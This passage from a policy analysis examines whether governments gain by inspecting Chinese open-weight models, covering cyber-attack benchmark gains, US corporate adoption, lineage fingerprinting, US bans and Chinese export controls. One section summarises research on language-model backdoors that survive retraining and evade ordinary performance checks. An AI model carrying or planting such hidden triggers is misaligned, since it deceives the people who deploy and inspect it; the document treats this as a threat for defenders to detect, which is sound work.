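The argument is also about one release at a time. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, and Kimi K3 scored 32% a month later. Moonshot could reasonably have said that publishing K3 added little to what was already public. But by mid-August GLM-5.3 had reached 54.4%, according to Z.ai figures that Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. The scores come from different testers and are not exactly comparable, but the best open model's score roughly doubled over three releases in two months. A government judging whether to encourage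 open release in general has to consider the total increase, even if each step seems small.

### What if the government cannot prevent the release?

Supporters of inspection also point out that the American, British and Japanese governments do not decide whether Z.ai publishes its weights. If criminals are going to get GLM-5.3 anyway, a government that ignores it faces the same harm without learning anything about the model.

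Once a model is public, a government faces the extra harm from its release whether or not it inspects the model. Inspecting is therefore better whenever it brings any benefit, however large that harm is. Part of the benefit may come from reducing the harm, since a government that knows what a model can attack can warn the likely victims.

This is a good argument for inspecting published models, but it does not show that the release helped. If the model had stayed private, the government would have had neither *B* nor *H*, so it is better off with the release only if *B* is greater than *H*.

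Inspectors can also get much of the warning without published weights, as the early test of Kimi K3 showed. *B* should therefore include only what the weights add to such a test, for example a chance to search for backdoors.

Governments have some influence over foreign releases. If Chinese companies publish their weights partly to win American customers, as a Zhipu product director has said, then American rules and purchases affect how much they publish. Chip controls and action against distillation could also limit how capable the published models are. A government that welcomes foreign releases because it can inspect them may therefore encourage more of them, and would be partly responsible for the resulting harm.

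### A gap of four to seven months

The most systematic estimate of the gap between open and closed models on cyber tasks is still UK AISI's from July 2026, which put it at four to seven months. UK AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare with the best closed models before attackers get similar ability without the safeguards.

The institute did not know whether open models would also match the unusually large advances that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. According to Anthropic's figures, GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at building attacks four to five months after Mythos Preview was announced. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Mythos 5, which scored 78.0% on ExploitBench, according to Baptista and Chen. The closed models were still ahead, but the best open one had reached the level of a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release in the spring.

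The House committees write that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. The gap has narrowed only slightly, to four or five months, but what models that far behind can do has changed more. In 2025, attackers using such a model had one of modest ability, but by August 2026 they had one that could sometimes build a complete attack by itself.

Low prices add to the problem. UK AISI calculated that a full run through a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 but only $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far, but an attacker with many possible targets can accept a much lower success rate.

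Inspection also becomes more valuable as open models improve, because a foreign government learns more about the best that China can build. But an analyst's report doesn't protect a bank until the bank changes its defences, which can take longer than the gap lasts. In June, South Korean regulators began discussing whether to relax rules that separate banks' networks from outside AI services, so that banks could use AI to find their own weaknesses. They were still considering it in October, after the breaches.

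A longer delay before a model's weights are released would help defenders without hindering inspectors much. Z.ai gave vetted security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3 before it released the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Foreign governments cannot force Z.ai to wait longer next time, but they could ask it to and offer to help with testing.

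## Does relying on a rival's models cancel the benefit of inspecting them?

Open release can also create a risk through ordinary business use. If officials say that anyone can inspect a Chinese model, companies may feel safe building on it, and it may spread through the economy faster than inspectors can examine it. The country would then know more about its rival's technology but also rely on it. There is good evidence that companies have adopted these models faster than inspectors have examined them, but much less evidence that inspection encourages companies to use them.

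### What two House committees found

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a 50-page report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They had begun in April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes Cursor, and added the delivery company DoorDash in July. All three companies provided documents and briefed the committees' staff. The committees also received classified briefings and held closed meetings with federal agencies, industry and academics. They made five main findings:

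1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of that use is hard to track.
2. Low cost, easy customisation and near-frontier performance drive adoption, and no American open model competes on both price and performance.
3. Much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and American firms sell Chinese developers training data.
4. Beijing deliberately uses open release to make other countries dependent, and Chinese developers have begun to charge for some uses.
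5. The risks are growing as the models improve, and ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how they behave.

According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot model. This became public only after an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model.

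Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the committees call the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive". Their evidence shows how companies use the models, but not how many do. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, cites one investor's rough estimate that 80% of American startups build on Chinese models.

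The committees' chairmen, both Republicans, compare the situation with Huawei. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE, threatened American networks. Small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think AI models will be harder to remove, because a company can download a model once, rename it and build it into other products.

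Researchers at a Chinese state academy wrote of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", which has been cited as evidence that Beijing wants foreign users to depend on Chinese models. Luong, however, leaves open whether China chose openness as a strategy or adapted to a shortage of chips. For a company that relies on Qwen, the motive matters less than what Alibaba or Beijing could do next.

### Price, not inspection, drives adoption

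The committees do not list the ability to inspect a model among the main reasons companies adopt it. Luong reports that in January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although both had the same score on a general index of ability. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to "a cheaper, open alternative". Official assurance probably had little effect on adoption, since downloads of DeepSeek's models had already soared when CAISI published its first report on them.

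Government inspectors have nevertheless fallen behind companies' use of AI models. DoorDash alone had deployed 25 model families, while the main published government evaluations cover only models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Those evaluations omit Qwen, which Airbnb uses to answer customers.

Governments may not know which models to test first. Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one, so their use of Chinese models would not appear in any developer's sales figures.

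This objection applies much less to the intelligence that inspection provides about a rival than to the assurance it gives domestic users, because the Chinese military wants the models too. The committees found a July tender for a Chinese military cyber training facility that required DeepSeek's models. Another military project called for running models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet.

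### The file a company already has

A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the developer does. When Kimi K3 came out, demand strained Moonshot's computers so much that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers, according to The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*. Once Moonshot published the weights, anyone with enough hardware could run K3 without Moonshot's computers.

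According to IANS, the committees also accept that a company hosting a model on American servers is much less likely to send its customers' data to China. The operator still needs to monitor an agent with internet access, as Cohere's experience showed, but can block the agent's connections.

Inspection works well here because what inspectors learn about a model file stays true for as long as the company uses it. But the developer will probably offer a better model within months, and the company will have to decide whether to adopt it.

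### The next version

Moonshot AI has already tightened its terms. Willison (2026) notes that the licence for Kimi K2, released in July 2025, added only one condition to a standard permissive licence, that very large commercial products display the model's name. The K3 licence requires some companies to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose. This applies to companies that sell access to language models as a service and that, together with their affiliates, have had more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months.

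The $20 million threshold counts all of a group's revenue, not just what it earns from K3. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls it "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. The newsletter Exploring ChatGPT cites a Reuters report that Moonshot is seeking up to 30% of revenue in some of these agreements.

A company as large as Airbnb could build K3 into a customer assistant without an agreement with Moonshot, because the licence exempts products in which the model only powers particular features. The company would still have to display "Kimi K3" prominently, as the licence requires for products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. But few companies have the hardware to run a model as large as K3. Companies that instead rent access from a cloud host depend on the host's agreement with Moonshot, even though the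 weights are public.

These terms should not hinder government inspectors. The licence exempts internal use, and a government laboratory does not sell access to models anyway.

It would be much worse for inspectors if developers stopped publishing their best models. Cheung and Wang say Beijing is moving towards a tiered system in which developers could release basic models freely, would need a security review for frontier models, and would have to keep the most sensitive ones in China. Jason Hsu writes for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that Chinese authorities have reportedly talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access.

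If that happened, a company that relied on Qwen could keep using an ageing model that inspectors can examine, or move to a newer service that they can't, if Alibaba still offered one abroad. Open release would have won customers for a closed product if companies moved to the newer service. The harm would depend on how easily those customers could leave.

### How hard is it to leave?

DoorDash told investigators that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models almost immediately in most other uses. Werdmuller (2026) explains in *American AI is locked down and proprietary. It's losing* that engineers can often connect their software to a different model's API and keep the same prompts. A company that has fine-tuned Qwen on its own records would have to fine-tune the replacement too, but it would presumably still have the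 records.

DoorDash had a reason to be optimistic, because it was answering investigators worried about its dependence. But even six months is much less than the roughly seven years Britain allowed for removing Huawei from its 5G networks. AI models are usually easier to replace than phone masts, although the chairmen are right that they are harder to find.

A company also needs a model to switch to. Bot Mutiny reports that the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, in the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed. Closed American models are more capable, but they tend to cost more, and customers cannot download and adapt them.

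The committees want an American programme to build open-weight models. Daniels and Dohmen (2026), in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, also call for more support for American open models, as does Hsu. Better substitutes would make inspection more useful, because a company that learned of a serious fault in Qwen could switch to another model without shutting down its service.

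### Finding models built on other models

A company may not know that it uses a Chinese model, because developers can release a derivative under a new name. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that companies rarely record how they alter models after downloading them. If inspectors found a fault in a Chinese model such as Qwen, they would struggle to work out which companies to warn.

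In *Models don't have passports* (August 2026), Chang, Shah and colleagues tested whether a model's ancestry can still be detected after another publisher retrains and renames it. They work at the network equipment company Cisco and at VAIL, a company that compares models' behaviour. They studied Nvidia's Nemotron models because Nvidia says which ones it built on Alibaba's Qwen, which on Meta's Llama and which on its own weights.

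The researchers used two methods. Cisco's compares the models' weights. VAIL's runs each model on the same fixed input and makes a numerical fingerprint from its raw outputs. For each Nemotron model, they found the most similar models in a catalogue and counted how many were Qwen models. Cisco's method used the 15 nearest out of 184, and VAIL's the 100 nearest out of 1,159. They then calculated

enrichment = Qwen's share of the nearest models / Qwen's share of the catalogue

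A value of 1 means that Qwen models turn up about as often as they would by chance.

| What Nvidia built on | Qwen's share of nearest models, Cisco's method | Qwen's share of nearest models, VAIL's method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen weights | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| Nvidia's own weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama weights | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| *Qwen's share of the whole catalogue* | *12.0%* | *14.9%* |

The models Nvidia built on Qwen showed an enrichment of 1.74 by Cisco's method and 1.89 by VAIL's. Google's models, which have no documented Qwen ancestry, showed no enrichment by either method. Traces of Qwen were therefore still detectable after Nvidia retrained and renamed the models.

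These averages would not be enough to show what a single unknown model was built on. A Nemotron model built on Qwen had about three Qwen models among its 15 nearest by Cisco's method, when chance alone would give about two. Qwen's share by VAIL's method ranged from 0% to 54% for models built on Qwen and from 1% to 38% for those built on Nvidia's own weights, so the two groups overlap a great deal.

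Cisco's tool can also compare two models directly, which would help an inspector who suspects that one was built from the other. But Chang and colleagues did not measure how often such comparisons are right, and they relied on models whose ancestry Nvidia had disclosed. A developer who wanted to hide a model's origin might be able to disguise it.

Even so, the study gives good reason not to judge a model by its publisher's nationality. Of the 46 Nemotron models in VAIL's catalogue, Nvidia built 27 on Qwen. An official who examined only models with Chinese names would miss those 27. Cisco points out that the publisher's country also does not determine who runs a model, receives its users' data or controls its updates.

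### Do derivatives inherit hidden behaviour?

Backdoors can survive further training, as they did in Anthropic's sleeper agents and Khilar's small models. Chang and colleagues cite research in which specially made backdoors also passed from one model to a second that learned from it. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), researchers trained a backdoored model on an unrelated task, and the hidden behaviour still worked about 40% of the time. The model did the new task almost exactly as well as one trained from a clean original, so a normal performance check would have missed the backdoor.

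However, a backdoor may not survive further training. Experiments in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) suggest that survival depends partly on how the attacker planted it. A fault in Qwen is therefore a reason to test the models built on it, but does not prove that they share the fault. Those models may also have faults even if inspectors find none in Qwen.

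Knowing a model's ancestry would make this testing much more efficient. If inspectors found a trigger in Qwen, they could try it on every model known to descend from Qwen. The committees propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models behind a product and where they came from. Chang and colleagues suggest it could also cover training data, licences and anyone who can still update the model. Suppliers might leave things out, but buyers could use fingerprints to catch some of the omissions.

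Inspection is most useful to a company like Airbnb, which knows that it runs Qwen and controls the servers. If CAISI warned of a backdoor in the version Airbnb runs, Airbnb would know it was affected and could switch if it had a substitute ready. Cursor's customers would have had no reason to think a warning about Moonshot's models concerned them before the independent developer identified the Moonshot model behind Composer 2. Governments could start by requiring their own suppliers to disclose which models they use and to have a tested replacement for each.

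## What would a split between American and Chinese AI do to inspection?

Companies may not get to choose when they stop using Chinese models. In 2026 Washington and Beijing both moved towards decoupling, the separation of the two countries' AI industries by law, export controls or commercial choice. Trivium China, which analyses Chinese policy, says the two governments are squeezing Chinese open models "from opposite ends of the pipeline".

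Inspectors can still download a Chinese model after the US bans its use, but a Chinese restriction can stop the developer from publishing a model at all. Measures that aren't about inspection could also end it, as American chip sanctions did in 2020 for most of Huawei's future products in Britain.

### The order against DeepSeek

On 20 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order telling federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them from their systems. The order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's technology, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026). The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek.

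Most of DHS's reasons concern DeepSeek's own service, which stores data in China and collects personal information. Those reasons don't apply to an agency that runs the weights on its own computers. DHS also warns that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", which is a reason to inspect them as well as to avoid using them.

The order does not apply to national security systems, so it doesn't stop the agencies most likely to search secretly for backdoors from working on those systems, though a law passed in December 2025 had already targeted DeepSeek's use in intelligence systems. Other agencies must request an exception in writing and give a "compelling justification", such as the effect on a mission-critical function. Bot Mutiny's detailed account of the text mentions no exemption for research or testing.

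CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, a civilian agency, so the order, read literally, covers it too. CAISI would have a strong case for an exception, since evaluating Chinese models is one of its duties. But agencies had to apply for one within 60 days of the order being issued. If that period began on 24 July, the date on the order, the deadline was 22 September, four weeks before the public notice. *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) instead dates the order to 26 June and describes the rule as a requirement to apply 60 days in advance.

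DHS probably did not mean to stop CAISI's tests, and CAISI may already have an exception. A sentence in the order stating an exception would have removed the doubt. According to CongressDocket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, a Senate bill to ban DeepSeek from those agencies would require the removal rules to include exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security researchers. Agencies would also have to document how they reduced the risk of any use under an exception.

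The government or a contractor may need to keep a copy of DeepSeek's weights to enforce the government's own ban. Finding undisclosed DeepSeek models inside other products can require comparing the weights in those products with DeepSeek's.

### Bans on hosting, imports and payments

The Commerce Department could impose a wider ban under its powers over foreign information and communications technology. The former State Department official who writes for Just Security says the department could use these powers to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending traffic to Chinese APIs. There are two precedents. The 2024 ban on Kaspersky covered a single company. In January 2025 the department prohibited a whole category of connected-car technology from suppliers subject to Chinese or Russian jurisdiction.

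A hosting ban would hurt small inspectors most. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran ran R1 and Qwen3 through Amazon's cloud to study code security, and could not have done so under such a ban. They could have downloaded the weights instead, but few academics have the hardware to run a model the size of Kimi K3. A government laboratory with its own computers could keep inspecting models as before. The official wants test results to determine which models, developers and uses the rule would cover, so this kind of ban would depend on inspection.

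After Kimi K3's release, officials suggested other measures, including an emergency declaration restricting commercial transactions involving Chinese models and export controls on imports, which a Just Security article opposing a ban calls a "puzzling idea". A free download may not be a commercial transaction. To end all inspection by companies and universities, the government would have to ban downloading or possessing the weights, with no exemption for researchers. Even then, it could not recall the copies people already have.

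The United States could also sanction developers. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026). Zhipu (Z.ai) is already on the Entity List, which provides some evidence of how listing affects inspection. The list restricts what Americans can export to Zhipu, not what they can download from it, and CAISI still tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

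Treasury sanctions could go further, because they can prohibit payments and contracts. If sanctions prohibited the agreement that Kimi K3's licence requires large hosts to sign, American cloud companies would have to stop offering K3 even without a hosting ban. Government laboratories, which don't need an agreement, could keep using it.

All these measures could also make Chinese developers less willing to publish their models. They publish partly to win foreign customers, and a ban would take away the American ones. Customers in the rest of the world may still be reason enough to publish. Chinese experts quoted in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026) expect American restrictions to do little to limit the models' global reach. But China's commerce ministry promised "all necessary measures" if the DeepSeek order causes substantive harm, and limiting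 what foreigners can download would be one way to retaliate.

### What Beijing has proposed

In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". His next point was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not yet decided how to balance them. Webster therefore disagrees with some observers who took the speech as a promise to keep Chinese models open. The phrase about open source also dates from a 2017 plan, written before today's language models existed.

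Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reports that China's commerce ministry had been leading closed-door talks with companies about limits since June, but that nothing had been decided.

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article, gives the tests for a large model. It would be restricted if it met any one of these:

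- training it took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion weights;
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max each have more than 2 trillion weights, which puts them over the draft's size limit. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but the draft covers it because of its ranking. All three are exempt from the controls because the draft excludes technology that has "already" entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also over the size limit, but it is not exempt because Baidu has not published it.

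The exemption protects the copies inspectors already have. It's less clear what happens to the next model, which is not in the public domain until its developer publishes it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry promised simplified licensing for open-source exports. That suggests the developer of a new restricted model would need a licence before publishing the weights, which officials could refuse. The ranking test would apply to the models foreign governments most want to examine.

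The draft would also restrict the kind of access an inspector would prefer. Deploying an unpublished restricted model on computers abroad would count as export. Foreigners could keep using restricted models through APIs, websites and apps, which the ministry does not count as export. If officials refused licences for the best models, foreign governments could still send questions to those models but could not inspect their weights.

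China would ban the export of some technologies altogether. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists large models trained on sensitive national data and agents that serve national defence. Foreign inspectors could never have downloaded those legally, so the ban would change little for them. The proposed restriction on AI-assisted searches for software flaws might matter more, depending on how officials interpret it, because general models such as GLM-5.3 are now good at finding such flaws.

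So far, Beijing does not seem to intend an immediate shutdown of AI exports. Leonhard Xu, a consultant at Sinolytics, notes in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) that an export control is usually not an export ban. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that nine days after the draft appeared, an account linked to the state broadcaster said AI companies could continue commercialising "as usual". In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke interprets the move as Beijing making clear that it can shut off the flow. That seems right, because exporters had to start registering some transfers on the day of the announcement, before the public consultation had led to a final rule.

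Beijing might use this power if it decides that China's best models are too dangerous to release openly. Mark Witzke, a researcher quoted by Shen (2026), thinks that may happen once they approach the cyber and biological risks of Anthropic's Mythos. GLM-5.3 has already partly reached that level on cyber. It roughly matched Mythos Preview at building attacks, and Z.ai published it in August without the government stopping it. Webster suggests that officials may feel they have time, because American models are ahead and new dangers will probably appear in them first. A serious accident in the United States could therefore lead China to stop releasing its best models openly.

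### Closing for money

A developer can also stop publishing without any order from Beijing, as Alibaba did for a time with its best Qwen 3.6 model. Webster points out that Alibaba has a large cloud business, so it has the computers to serve customers itself and can sell them other services. A startup with few chips gains less from closing its model, because it couldn't serve everyone who wanted it.

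American chip controls may therefore help keep some Chinese models open. If Moonshot could buy all the chips it wanted, it might prefer to sell K3 only through its own service. The controls can also delay new models. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to those chips entirely. Inspectors would then have longer to study each model but would get new evidence less often.

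Revenue-sharing licences give Chinese developers less reason to stop releasing model weights openly. Alibaba, which publishes its top models again, now seeks a share of what outside hosts earn from them, as Moonshot does. This lets it make money from a model that foreign governments can also download. American sanctions or a hosting ban would cut off some of that income, so a ban on use could also lead developers to close their models in this way.

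Inspectors keep the old models but can only query the new one, whether a company closes it for commercial reasons or a government refuses it an export licence. The company's decision is easier to reverse, however, as Alibaba showed within the same year.

### Chips and software

Inspection could also become harder while the weights stay public, if developers design their models for Chinese chips. A weights file is only a table of numbers, so in principle any sufficiently large computer can run it. In practice, the developer chooses a number format and writes software that suits particular chips. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights fit in a 1.56-terabyte download, which works out at about 4.5 bits each:

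1.56 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits / 2.8 × 10¹² weights ≈ 4.5 bits per weight

A chip that cannot calculate directly with such short numbers can expand them to a longer format without changing their values. But it may round the results of later steps differently or add numbers in a different order, and either can change the answer. Suppose a chip keeps only four digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000, the result rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001.

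Such a rounding difference is usually too small to affect a language model's answer. Occasionally, though, two possible next words are almost equally likely, and the rounding determines which one the model picks. The rest of the answer can then differ too. Average scores should hardly change, but two governments with identical files could no longer expect identical answers to every question.

Faulty or missing software is a bigger danger than rounding. A foreign laboratory that had to rewrite a developer's software for different chips could introduce the kind of error that made GLM-5.3 look nearly harmless in Japan's first test. Reproducing the developer's published scores, as CAISI does, would catch a badly broken setup. It could still miss an error that affects only unusual prompts, which are the prompts inspectors need to test when searching for triggers.

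There is little sign of such a split yet. The former State Department official, who is critical of Chinese models, accepts that they can run on American hardware, and Hugging Face and Airbnb have both run them without relying on the developers' computers. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has said that Moonshot obtained advanced chips directly and used more of them in Thailand. If so, Moonshot, which developed K3, probably worked with much the same hardware that foreign inspectors use.

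Chinese developers have a commercial reason to keep their models running on American chips, because most foreign customers use those chips. That reason would weaken if those customers were no longer allowed to use the models. Inspectors could in theory buy Chinese chips, but outside China this carries a legal risk. In May 2025 the US government announced that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated its export controls. Geopolitechs' *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* explains that officials then softened the announcement to a warning about the risks but left the underlying guidance unchanged. A European university might reasonably decide not to buy the chips. The US government could solve this for inspectors by explicitly exempting them.

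### Four possible outcomes

The table shows what would remain of the three benefits of open release: checking models used at home, learning about a rival, and sharing evidence with allies.

| Outcome | Checking models used at home | Learning what the rival can build | Evidence that allies can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights public, use allowed | Inspectors can test and search the file that companies run | Inspectors can study the rival's best published models in full | Any government can repeat a test on an identical copy |
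| Weights public, use banned, testing exempt | Needed mainly to find banned models inside other products | The same at first, but less if developers lose their reason to publish | The same, and useful to allies that still allow the models |
| API only | Inspectors can test behaviour, but the developer can change the model and see the tests | Inspectors can measure ability, with the developer's safeguards on | Governments can compare results but cannot prove they tested the same model |
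| No access | Only old copies can be checked | Inspectors rely on old copies, publications, leaks and spying | Hard to share if the source is secret |

A ban on using Chinese models need not end inspection. It removes much of the need to check models at home, because fewer companies run them, but the other reasons for inspecting them remain nearly as strong. The effect on inspection depends on whether the ban clearly exempts testing and whether that exemption covers people outside government. HiddenLayer, CrowdStrike and Hirundo did work on Chinese models of a kind that no government has published, and a ban that let only CAISI keep the weights would have prevented it.

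After an American ban, an ally that still allowed Qwen would need to check it as much as before, but might get less help from American companies that no longer had customers using it.

Inspection would suffer much more if the developer stopped releasing its models' weights. Inspectors could still run most of the tests CAISI has published, but they could not reconstruct triggers, compare derivatives with their originals or test a model with its refusals removed.

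Governments' ability to inspect Chinese AI would decline gradually, because nobody can withdraw Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 now. These models would become less useful for judging China's best abilities within months, as newer models overtook them. They would stay useful for longer for studying products and military systems built on them.

### Leaks, spies and agreements

After a closure, a government could still get the weights if someone leaked or stole them. A leaked file is a poor substitute for a published one because the developer provides no hash to check it against, so an inspector can't be sure that it is complete and unaltered. Comparing the model's answers with those from the developer's API would help but would not prove that the file is authentic.

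Spies might get something better than an open release, such as the training data. But a government that learned of a backdoor this way would struggle to warn the public without revealing how it knew. Its allies could not repeat the test, and a small country without a large intelligence service would probably get nothing.

The remaining possibility is for the governments to agree on access without exchanging weights. Just Security's article on regulation notes that developers must already submit models to China's internet regulator before releasing them to the public there, although the checks focus on controlling content. American developers voluntarily give their own government early access to closed models. Each government could run an agreed set of tests on its own country's models and share the results. But neither could verify what the other reported, and neither would report a backdoor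 it had planted itself. A neutral testing body would be more credible, and the same article suggested inviting China to help build one at the AI talks planned for September.

The talks led to something more modest, a dialogue between the two governments on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to AsiaOne. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Neither side has announced shared testing. The incident channel could still help CAISI ask Beijing about something alarming it found in a Chinese model, but CAISI would first need a model it could examine.
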